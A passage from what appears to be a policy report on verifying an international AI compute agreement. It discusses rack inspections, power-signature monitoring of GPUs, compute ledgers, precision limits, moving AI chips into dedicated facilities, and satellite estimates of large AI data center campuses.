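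The bank could also object that it never agreed to be inspected, since it has nothing to declare. Its strongest protection is random selection, with a limit on the number of racks. A sample of 100 from 3,000 leaves 97% of the racks closed, and the bank can check that the inspectors drew the sample at random instead of targeting its most interesting equipment. In return, it must accept that inspectors may open *any* of its racks, because the storage firm could otherwise hide accelerators in racks rented in the bank's name.

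### Daley's warning about proving the negative

Opening 267 racks gives stronger evidence than opening 100, but the parties cannot calculate which number they should choose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a historical parallel. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

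Daley argues that the difficulties of verification make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI can add to the problem, because better analysis finds more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data. A state therefore has to consider what a rival might later learn from today's records with better tools.

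To slow this cycle, Daley proposes monitoring with what the article calls *filterability*. Inspectors would get the information needed to check compliance with the treaty separately from everything else, and the inspected party could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Daley thinks no one has yet proven that this can be done for advanced computing against a hostile state.

Opening racks comes closer to meeting this standard than most other methods. The bank's employee stands beside the inspector, sees the same things, and can read the tally before it leaves the building. Nobody can stop an inspector from remembering a firewall's model number, but one remembered detail is less useful than a database. Power readings are riskier, since years of them could show when a company trains its models or how often its equipment fails. Inspectors should read them on site and take away only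 their conclusions.

Daley's other point, "We will not prove the negative," is harder to answer. Even after opening 300 racks, inspectors would miss a group of four hidden racks about two times in three. Those racks could hold 128 H100s, eight times the draft agreement's limit. At 8-bit precision, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft bans training, in about three months. Opponents of an agreement could always point to a gap like this, just as opponents of the test ban pointed to explosions that a large underground cavity might muffle.

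Daley suggests aiming to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. That standard is reasonable, but yearly visits would not meet it even for the larger hidden clusters. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so an inspection would probably find the chips only after the training run had ended and someone had copied the model. A visit can still deter a company that would lose 1,000 expensive chips if inspectors found them. To interrupt the run, inspectors would need information between visits, such as alerts from power meters on the racks or shipping records that show the chips arriving.

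## Telling AI work from other work on shared accelerators

Inspectors could confirm that all 5,224 declared accelerators are in the invented building and still not know what the chips do after the inspection. The weather service could simulate the atmosphere by day and train a language model by night on the same 512 H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips perform about 8.8 × 10²¹ operations in a 12-hour night. The training run would pass the draft agreement's reporting limit of 10²² on the second night and reach its training ban at 10²⁴ after 114 nights.

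The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how an owner is using its chips, the owner must switch them off. This rule would apply even to a weather service that couldn't show it was using its chips for forecasting.

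### Five ways to handle work that isn't AI

Baker and colleagues list five options for non-AI work on data center GPUs. The owner can move the work to other chips or do it with neural networks. Otherwise, inspectors and the owner can verify the work with a separate method, classify it as non-AI, or inspect it openly.

If the weather service ran its simulations on ordinary processors, inspectors could treat anything left on its H100s as AI work. But memory speed usually limits weather simulations, and a 56-core Xeon reads about 307 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for an H100. The service would need about 5,600 Xeons to replace its 512 H100s, and they would draw about 2 megawatts, nearly three times as much as the H100s and their servers. The Xeons also have matrix units. By total processing performance, they would add up to about 650 H100-equivalents, more than the chips they replaced,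 so the move would help inspectors only if the service bought processors without matrix units.

A cloud company could reserve its H100s for AI and offer everyone else servers without GPUs. It would lose customers whose simulations need GPUs, and it would still have to detect anyone running other work on the H100s.

Weather services can already do some of their forecasting with AI, as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts does. Inspectors could then check that forecasting with the same tools they use on a language model. The draft agreement encourages AI research for specific purposes such as climate modeling, so a weather service would probably get permission. However, AI forecasting models learn from weather records that simulations help to produce, so the service couldn't give up simulation entirely. A cloud company also couldn't reasonably tell an aircraft designer to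 replace the equations of airflow with a neural network.

**Verifying the work by repeating parts of it.** Baker and colleagues suggest a method similar to *proof-of-learning*, in which a developer saves copies of a model during training and a checker repeats a few stretches of the training to see whether one copy leads to the next. The weather service could save its simulated atmosphere once an hour. Inspectors would pick some of those hours at random, rerun the simulation for them on a computer they trust, and compare the results. Tiny rounding differences grow quickly in weather simulations, so each rerun would have to be short and the comparison would have to allow for small mismatches.

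The repeats would also show how much computing the simulations need. The 512 chips supply 12,288 chip-hours a day. If the declared simulations account for only 8,000, the service has to explain the other 4,288. This method could work well for an owner with one or two large programs. The cloud company would need a separate method for each kind of job its customers run, which is realistic only for the biggest jobs.

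Inspectors can look for signs of AI work in a job's code, in how data moves between chips, or in the design of the cluster. In many weather simulations, each chip handles one patch of the map and mostly exchanges data with the chips handling neighboring patches. Chips that train a model together have to combine their changes to the model across the whole group. The design of the cluster is less useful for telling these two apart, because a weather service's fast network suits both.

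Of the five options, classification is the most practical for the cloud company, because the company can probably recognize a large training job without reading the customer's code. But inspectors would have to trust the company's labels or find a way to test them.

A national weather service publishes its forecasts, and its simulation code may be public too. It could let inspectors read the code, watch jobs start and compare the output with the published forecast. That would take much less work than inventing a new method of proof, unless the service also forecasts for the armed forces. Inspectors would still need to know that the code they read was the code that ran. A cloud company couldn't do this, because it has no right to show inspectors its customers' programs and data.

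### Reading the electricity supply

Inspectors who use their own meter don't have to rely on the owner's logs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because the electrical pattern is quieter while the chip updates the model's weights than during the rest of the cycle.

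The non-AI recordings covered an idle chip and short routines such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. A weather model combines many routines, so the 97% may not apply to it. *PACER* (2026) gives some evidence from fuller scientific programs, though its purpose was to study power peaks on an AMD MI300X. Machine-learning jobs had frequent, high peaks. Of six scientific and graph-analysis programs, only Lulesh, a physics simulation, had a significant share of peaks more than 20% above the chip's rated power. This pattern is promising, but a national laboratory would often be wrongly suspected if one in six of its non-AI programs looked like AI.

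A single meter for a whole facility would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data and detected at least 96% of training runs when the owner did not try to hide them. Their method identifies training by its rhythm, which repeats about once a second. Non-AI programs with a similar rhythm also trigger it, possibly including weather simulations, which advance in regular time steps.

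### Kimpson's test of declared work

These methods all try to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded what permitted work looks like and flagged anything different. Inspectors can use this approach without examples of every forbidden job, but they need the owner to declare all of its permitted ones.

The hardware was one H200 NVL, a version of the H200 GPU that fits in an ordinary server slot, running a small language model with 168 million parameters. A probe on the GPU's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted activities were reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, while training was prohibited and was run both openly and, in separate tests, hidden in five ways.

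Kimpson's software divided the recordings into five-second windows and measured 25 features of each, such as how the current's variation was spread across frequencies. It learned the normal pattern from permitted work alone. It then set an alarm level so that 95% of the windows from separate recordings of permitted work fell below it.

The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including the disguised kinds. Kimpson also tested it as a continuous monitor, with training episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes mixed into declared work. To limit false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

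The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time, as the breakdown shows.

| Work on the GPU | Hours monitored | Alarms | Share of time in alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, declared | 8.35 | 1 | Close to 0% |
| Generating answers, declared | 0.475 | 0 | 0% |
| Simple non-AI jobs, undeclared | 0.95 | 4 | 99.8% |

Less than half an hour of active declared work is too little to establish a false alarm rate. Kimpson calculates that the true rate while the GPU generates answers could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. Even if each chip raised only one alarm every 8.8 hours, a large site with 4,096 separately monitored chips would produce about 465 alarms an hour, which would overwhelm inspectors. They would need a way to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

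The non-AI jobs were simple routines, such as multiplying large matrices, and they kept the alarm on almost continuously. An alarm therefore means the chip is doing something its owner didn't declare, which may or may not be AI. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and which can have an innocent explanation.

This could suit the weather service quite well. Inspectors would first record its usual simulations, and a training run at night should then look different. But Kimpson didn't test a weather simulation or any group of chips working together. The cloud company, by contrast, could start more than 12,000 jobs a day for customers with very different programs. Inspectors would need a recording of every kind of job, and a new customer with an unusual program would set off the alarm on the first day.

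The method also depends on the quality of the *reference*, the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle, which inspectors would at least notice. In another test, the recordings used to learn the normal pattern lacked idle time, but those used to set the alarm level included it. This raised the alarm level so high that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also stayed quiet during declared work, so inspectors would have had no reason to doubt it. An owner can cause the same kind of silent failure by running training while inspectors record the reference.

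Inspectors would have to supervise the recording of the reference and spread it over several days, because in one check, a detector using a reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary answer generation on other days. They should also run known training jobs from time to time to test that the alarm still works. Kimpson didn't tailor the five disguises to this detector, so the 99.9% doesn't show how well the method would work against a government that had studied it.

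### Keeping accounts of computing time

Another approach is to make companies account for their chips' time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a ledger for AI companies that agree to slow down by shifting computing power from research to serving customers. The ledger works in four steps.

1. The company logs each job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Depending on the job, it also records the model, code and data.
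2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much time the chips spent idle. AI tools and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that could not.
3. It publishes the share of each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not advancing AI capabilities.
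4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In one illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing for research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. In another, a company that is slowing down has cut that research to 20% of its computing.

Dean and Larsen designed the ledger for AI companies, so a shared data center would need an extra category for work that isn't AI. The arithmetic would be the same. Over two weeks, the weather service's 512 H100s supply 172,032 chip-hours, which it might log as 130,000 for simulation, 20,000 for AI forecasting and 22,032 idle. A correct total wouldn't rule out hidden training, because the owner could enter training as simulation or idle time. The auditor could compare the idle hours with the operator's power readings and repeat part of a simulation to see whether 130,000 chip-hours is reasonable.

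Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Over two weeks, 6% of the cloud company's chip-hours would be about 83,000, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10²³ operations at 40% of peak speed. That is twelve times the draft agreement's reporting limit. A 6% error is tolerable when checking whether a company has cut its research by two-thirds, but far too large for finding a single forbidden training run.

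### When the company may not keep customers' data

Some customers of AI companies have *zero data retention*, meaning the company does not keep their prompts or the answers. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the company wouldn't log transcripts for these customers, but it would still log the model, the chip-hours and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

An auditor could use those numbers to test whether an entry is plausible. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token, so an H100 working at peak speed would take about 39 hours to process a billion tokens. Real systems are slower, so several hundred hours might be normal, but ten thousand would need an explanation. The auditor still couldn't tell what the customer asked for, or whether the customer was collecting the answers to train another model.

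The cloud company in the invented building has even less to log, because its customers choose the software. It may have no token counts or transcripts. It could list jobs without these records as unclassified, and an agreement could limit the total unclassified chip-hours each customer may buy across all providers. At 40% of peak speed, 10²² operations take about 7,000 chip-hours on H100s, so a limit somewhat below that would keep most unclassified jobs under the draft's reporting level.

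Customers who need more could keep their own records and show them to the auditor. They could also use *confidential computing*, which encrypts data while a chip works on it and can produce a signed record of which program ran. An auditor could then check the program without seeing a hospital's scans or a bank's accounts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks recent chips such as the H100 make this possible today, at limited scale and for less sensitive work. A company guarding its most valuable model, or a state worried that a rival has tampered with the chips, would want much stronger security.

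A signed record covers only the jobs the owner presents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is part of the research on proving that nothing else ran on a cluster. It deliberately does not address which jobs an agreement should allow, so it would complement a method for classifying them.

### Restricting the precision of numbers

Scher and colleagues' draft would let the agreement's technical body restrict "the numerical precision of chip operations" to separate AI from other work. The draft covers this in one line and doesn't say which formats to restrict. The most obvious restriction would stop scientific clusters from using 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which speed up AI training but are too imprecise for many simulations.

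An H100 is about 15 times slower with 64-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. If the weather service's chips could use only 64-bit numbers, a training run that now takes 57 continuous days would take about 2.3 years. The model would also need four times as much memory. The service could still train small models, but its chips would be poorly suited to hiding a large run.

How much the rule burdens scientists depends on which number formats it allows. Many simulations, including the main forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, have moved from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers to save time. Moving back would double the memory they need and, where memory speed is the limit, roughly double their running time. To keep its forecasts on schedule, the Centre might have to buy another 512 H100s for about $16 million at 2025 prices.

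A rule that also allowed ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would avoid most of that expense. The H100 does 32-bit arithmetic no faster than 64-bit, so the rule would slow training just as much. It would have to exclude a faster mode in which the chip accepts 32-bit numbers but shortens them before multiplying.

The rule would still have other drawbacks. The weather service couldn't run its AI forecasts efficiently on the restricted chips and would need a separate, unrestricted group for them. Some scientific software does most of its calculations with short numbers and then corrects the result, and newer mathematical libraries can build a 64-bit answer out of many 8-bit calculations. These programs would lose the speed they gain from using short numbers. Some chips would also be poorly suited to the rule. For example, the H20 is so slow with 64-bit numbers that a strict 64-bit rule would make it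 almost useless for science.

A precision limit would work for the cloud company only on machines it set aside for simulation, because the company would lose its AI customers if it imposed the limit on all 4,096 H100s.

Enforcement is a bigger obstacle than cost. Inspectors couldn't rely on a software setting, because the owner could reverse it. They would need a lock built into the chip or securely added to it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop the best on-chip controls, with weaker versions possible within months. The draft also suggests limiting the connections between chips, because training needs faster ones than running a finished model does. That would suit the weather service poorly, because its chips have to exchange data throughout a simulation.

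### What inspectors could use now

The methods are at very different stages.

| Method | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moving work to other chips | Ordinary processors | Money, and processors without matrix units |
| Open inspection | Experts who can read code and watch jobs | Access to confidential work |
| Ledger of chip-hours | Job logs and billing records | Common categories, and audits that can expose deliberate fraud |
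| Confidential computing | Limited use for less sensitive work | Security against hostile states |
| Repeating non-AI jobs | General techniques for saving and rerunning work | A tested method for each important kind of program |
| Monitoring electric current | Experiments on single GPUs | Tests on real clusters and whole scientific programs |
| Precision limits | A proposal | A lock that the owner can't undo |

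In 2025, the United Nations scientific advisers listed the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that inspectors could verify then or in the near future. That seems right for the amount, but inspectors can verify allocation mainly where the owner cooperates. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. The research is active, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods including confidential computing, repeated computations and physical sensors.

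Under an agreement that started tomorrow, inspectors could still check a good deal at the weather service by reading the simulation code, auditing a ledger and repeating sample jobs, with some tolerance for error. At the cloud company, they could audit billing records and limit unclassified hours, but they would depend heavily on what the company and its customers told them.

Inspectors could also talk to the staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs the methods closest to being ready, because neither needs new technology. A frontier AI project involves hundreds of people, any of whom might report it, but a nighttime training run on 512 borrowed chips might involve only a handful, whom a government could choose for their loyalty.

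## Moving AI chips into dedicated facilities

Many of the inspectors' problems in the hypothetical building, such as having to open the bank's racks, arise because AI chips share the building with other computing. States could avoid some of these problems by moving AI chips out of shared buildings. Scher and colleagues propose a version of this in Article V of their draft agreement.

### What Article V requires

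Under Article V, every covered chip cluster (more than 16 H100-equivalents) must be in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can monitor. States would have 120 days to find their clusters and move them into such facilities. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state may not use so many sites that monitoring them all becomes infeasible, and the technical body can require the state to consolidate further.

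The draft is less strict about what else a declared facility can contain. Parties only "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with "non-ancillary non-AI computer hardware". The draft doesn't define *ancillary*. The word presumably covers the network switches and disks that accelerators depend on, but not a bank's payment system.

Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger data center, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already use computers remotely.

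The hypothetical building could therefore comply without any tenant moving if the state declared it. The tenants would have to separate only if the state pursued the aim of avoiding shared facilities or the technical body asked for fewer sites.

### What START I actually said

Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as a precedent. The treaty allowed intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities, because converted missiles are a cheap way to launch satellites. Scher and colleagues write that Article III banned the missiles there and that this made monitoring easier, but Article III deals mainly with how to count weapons. The relevant limits are in Article IV of the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Each side could have five space-launch facilities, with 20 launchers in total. The treaty also required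 at least 100 kilometers between a space-launch facility and a missile base. A note in *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) records that the parties later relaxed one of the limits.

These limits also had a different purpose. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty (hosted by FAS), they were meant to stop either side from quickly adding missiles to its force or reloading its launchers. Inspectors had no right to visit the space-launch facilities. Scher and colleagues also want to prevent a sudden breakout from their agreement, and the precedent supports that part of their case. But it does little to show that separation helps inspectors.

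Other parts of START I are closer precedents. The treaty required separate air bases for bombers that carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, bombers with other nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear bombers. According to the US analysis, this made each side more confident that the other was not secretly arming the wrong bombers with cruise missiles. The treaty also required visible differences between these categories, but two H100s that differ only in the software they run look identical.

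START I also capped missile storage and repair sites at 50 for each side, because a fixed quota of inspections would be useless if a state could keep adding sites. That supports the draft's limit on the number of locations. The treaty listed where rocket motors for mobile missiles could be, so a single motor anywhere else was a violation.

### The argument for separation

The case for dedicated facilities depends on four claims:

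1. Mixing AI chips with other hardware makes an agreement harder to check.
2. States can separate them in a reasonable time.
3. Separating them costs less than checking mixed sites.
4. Owners lose little by using their chips remotely.

Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that separating AI chips from other hardware is "not strictly necessary", and that changing current practice could be more inconvenient than monitoring mixed sites. They still think that gathering clusters into declared facilities is the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the chips.

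### How much separation helps inspectors

Scher and Thiergart list moving AI chips into dedicated facilities as a distinct verification method, because other equipment undermines checks based on a site's total power use. In the hypothetical building, 1,000 hidden H100s would draw 1.4 megawatts, or 3.5% of the total. The declared accelerators of the cloud company, the weather service and the film studio draw about 6.7 megawatts. If those accelerators had their own building, 1,000 hidden H100s would raise its power use by 21%. The owner could hide the increase by switching off declared chips, but would then be running no more chips than it had declared.

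A dedicated building would also be quicker to search. The three tenants' 728 machines would fit in about 160 racks. At five minutes per rack, one pair of inspectors could open them all in a little over 13 hours, and no bank employee would have to accompany them.

Someone could still hide accelerators among the 3,000 racks of ordinary equipment left in the old building. But accelerators would no longer have a legitimate reason to be there, which would help inspectors. At present, a delivery of H100 servers attracts no attention because the cloud company receives them regularly. After the move, any such delivery to the old building would be suspicious.

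Separating the chips does much less to show what they are doing, although that is the reason Scher and colleagues give for separating them. The weather service could still train a model at night in a dedicated facility, and the cloud company's customers would still run whatever they liked. A power meter for the whole site would pick up less background noise, but inspectors could get much the same result in the shared building by metering the circuits to each cage.

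### Finding somewhere to put the chips

Removing the servers would be easier than finding somewhere else to run them. One crew working around the clock at four servers an hour could remove all 728 in about eight days, but the tenants would then need 6.7 megawatts of power and cooling elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation may take longer than finding the chips, because the receiving facilities may have to expand. Scher and Thiergart rate separation as highly feasible but expect it to take one to two years, much longer than a 120-day deadline would allow. Power is a particular obstacle, and Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects American developers to wait longer for electricity and to move to less favorable locations after the 2026 elections.

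Some projects have been much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. But the company used an existing factory and temporary gas turbines, and hundreds of owners could not all do the same at once.

Swapping tenants between existing buildings would avoid most new construction. Six buildings like the hypothetical one would together have about 40 megawatts of declared accelerators, enough to fill one building. If all the accelerators moved into one of the six, its ordinary tenants could move into the space freed in the other five. The total power would stay the same, but halls designed for disks would need new cooling, and a bank with no accelerators might have to move its entire operation.

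### The cost of moving and the cost of checking

The cost depends mostly on how long the chips are out of service. Suppose the cloud company's 4,096 H100s rent for $2 an hour each. If each is offline for three days, the company loses about $590,000 in rent, less than half a percent of what the chips cost at 2025 prices. If the new space isn't ready and the chips sit idle for 120 days, the company loses almost $24 million.

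OPCW inspections give a rough estimate of what it would cost to inspect a mixed data center instead. Dividing the organization's €33 million verification budget for 2026 by its 210 planned industry inspections gives about €157,000 per inspection. This figure is too high because the budget also covers other work. At that rate, four visits a year would cost about €630,000. A quick move could pay for itself in a year or two if it made all those visits unnecessary, but a 120-day outage would cost about as much as 30 years of visits.

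Even after the chips are moved, inspectors would have to visit the new facility and sometimes the old building. Separation is therefore plausibly cheaper only where suitable space is already available. Owners would pay for the move, and governments would pay for the inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take private property for public purposes, but it would have to compensate the owners.

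### What the tenants would lose

The effects on the building's tenants would vary.

| Tenant | Would it move? | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Yes, 514 servers | Fast connection to its rented disks |
| Weather service | Yes, 64 servers | Forecasting capacity during the move |
| Film studio | Yes, 150 machines | Quick access to large film files |
| Hospital | Only if the rule ignores who controls the chips | Control over a server with patient data |
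| Two small firms | Only if the rule ignores who controls the chips | Little, apart from the disruption |
| Bank and storage firm | No, unless tenants swap buildings | The storage firm loses a customer |

The cloud company's customers already work remotely and might not notice the change, but the company's disks would probably have to move with the chips. If the company keeps 5 petabytes of data in Hall 4, its 400 Gbit/s cable can transfer all of it in about 28 hours. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection to another site, the transfer would take 46 days.

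AI services also need ordinary processors. In a chatbot service, these may check passwords, search documents and run code that the model writes. If they are 500 kilometers from the accelerators, the signal's round trip adds at least 5 milliseconds to each exchange. A user wouldn't notice one delay, but 1,000 exchanges in sequence would add at least 5 seconds.

A workable rule would therefore have to allow disks and ordinary processors in the same facility as the accelerators. If this exemption were too broad, a company could describe its entire business as ancillary and again host AI and other computing in one building. The exemption could cover only equipment that the accelerators use and that the same company controls or rents, and the state could declare the amount of exempt equipment.

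Moving chips is harder for hospitals and banks, because law, contracts or their own security policies may require them to keep certain data on their premises. The hospital in the invented building doesn't have this problem, since it already keeps its server elsewhere. But a hospital with 24 H100s in its basement would exceed the draft's limit and might be unable to send patients' scans to another site. The state could declare the basement as a facility and leave the chips there. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This might suit a hospital, although the provision is intended for national security.

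Owners who use their chips remotely must also rely on the security of someone else's building. Cloud customers choose to do this and can change providers, but an owner under the draft might have little choice. Feldman (2026) warns in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can rent the server next door instead of hacking its American rival. Moving the bank out would not prevent this, and a facility for many small clusters could make the problem worse by putting competing AI companies side by side.

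### Easier to seize or attack

Consolidation makes chips easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. If a state broke the agreement, others could find its chips and shut them down, and knowing this might deter it from cheating. But the same vulnerability might discourage states from joining. A state with its chips spread evenly over 20 buildings would lose 5% of its computing power if it lost one, but with only two facilities, it would lose half. A company with chips abroad would also lose more if the host government seized a facility.

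Data centers are already attractive targets. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for American developers, attributes this to their concentrated data, restricted chips and vulnerable control systems. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centers will draw more attention from adversaries who want to harm a rival.

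Moving AI chips into dedicated facilities would at least protect the other tenants of a shared building. An attack on the shared building could also stop the bank's payments and destroy the storage firm's backups, while an attack on a dedicated facility would mostly affect AI services. A treaty could reduce the risk to the chips by limiting the number of sites, as START I did for missile storage, but setting the limit high enough that states don't have to concentrate their chips in a few places. With a limit of 50, for example, a state could still spread its chips widely, and inspectors would know how many sites they had to visit.

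### Separating halls instead of buildings

A milder rule would let AI chips and ordinary computing share a building but not a hall. The invented building almost complies, because all of its installed accelerators are in Halls 1 and 2. The cloud company would only have to move its two spare servers out of the storeroom. The hospital and the two small firms could stay in Hall 1, since their servers contain accelerators too. The operator would meter Halls 1 and 2 separately from the rest of the building, and the rule would ban accelerators from Halls 3 and 4.

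| | Shared building as it is | Separate halls | Dedicated facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines to move | 0 | 2 | 728 |
| Power needed at another site | None | None | 6.7 megawatts |
| Rise in the meter reading if 1,000 H100s join the declared ones | 3.5% | 21% | 21% |
| Ordinary racks where chips could be hidden | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000, in the old building |

Separate halls in one building would provide most of the benefit of separate buildings at very little cost. Their main weakness is that they still share a loading dock and a ceiling. Someone could hide accelerators in one hall and connect them with a short cable to a cloud company's cluster in another. A cable between two buildings would have to run under a street or through a telecom company's network, which would leave permits or bills for inspectors to find.

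The rule would be more demanding for the cloud provider that scatters 500 H100 servers across a region, one to a rack. The provider would have to move them into about 125 racks in a few halls, which might make its services slower or more vulnerable to a local power failure. But inspectors would gain more than in the hypothetical building, because they could treat an accelerator in any of the provider's other racks as a violation.

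Better chip security could eventually make both dedicated facilities and separate halls unnecessary. Scher and colleagues think on-chip controls could let inspectors check chips remotely, wherever they are. They expect the controls to take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips could then take another one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips, while replacing the chips with new ones might take four. On those estimates, remote monitoring of existing chips could be ready in three to seven years. A state that spent two years building dedicated facilities might need them for only one more year, whereas separate halls would cost little to set up or abandon.

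## Whether gigawatt campuses make frontier compute easier to account for

A few AI sites now run more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of computing equipment, over 25 times as much as the invented building. Their owners built them for AI, so the accelerators are already in one place and no rule would have to make anyone move them. Negotiators could therefore leave out shared buildings and ask states to declare only the large campuses. The argument for this is that the campuses are too big to hide, each has few operators and one main use, and together they hold most of the computing power that matters. If all of that is true, declaring a few dozen sites would account for most of the risk.

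### How outsiders find and measure a campus

In late November 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed 99 AI sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at an estimated 1.246 gigawatts. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX formerly called xAI.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains where such figures come from. The group usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, researchers found freshly cleared land in Madison County and buildings that matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

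A data center can look much like a warehouse from above. Three features together give it away: cooling units with large fans, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and a substation. The cooling units also show roughly how much equipment is inside. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

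IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site states how much water the towers can handle, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

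Air quality permits can also help estimate a site's power capacity. American operators normally need a permit that lists their diesel generators, because these pollute the air, and many operators install enough generators to run the whole site. The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than that, so counting generators can underestimate their capacity.

If the number of chips is known, the calculation is more reliable. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses a document that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. It lists three groups of GPU servers that use about 210, 220 and 400 megawatts. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, so the site's IT power in June 2026 was:

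(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 megawatts

The cooling equipment in the images pointed to about 850 megawatts, and the gas turbines that supply the site pointed to about 900. If a government wanted to hide chips, inspectors couldn't rely on its company's filing, but they would still have these two estimates.

### How far off the estimates can be

In theory, the cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same figures. Across all its methods, Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

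If the power estimate for Colossus 2 could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range is about 890 to 1,740 megawatts. Suppose the United States declared the site at 1,000 megawatts when the true figure was 1,246. The declaration would be well within that range, but it would leave out about 290,000 H100-equivalents, the same number that 60 of the invented buildings hold. Satellite images can show that a campus exists, but inspectors would have to go inside to count its chips.

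Larger errors happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own accelerators.

The figures also go out of date quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. Within weeks, the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen by 300 megawatts and about 363,000 H100-equivalents. If states update a register every 90 days, it could easily miss a change that large for two months or more. Research firms also disagree. According to Data Center Richness'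 *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth when Epoch AI expected it to be the first to reach a gigawatt.

### Two sites where the images contradicted the company

Outside estimates are most useful when they can expose a false statement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two cases.

In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, and planned to open it by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows builders had not finished the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In its April announcement,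 Khazna also gave a more realistic date of December 2026 for finishing the first phase.

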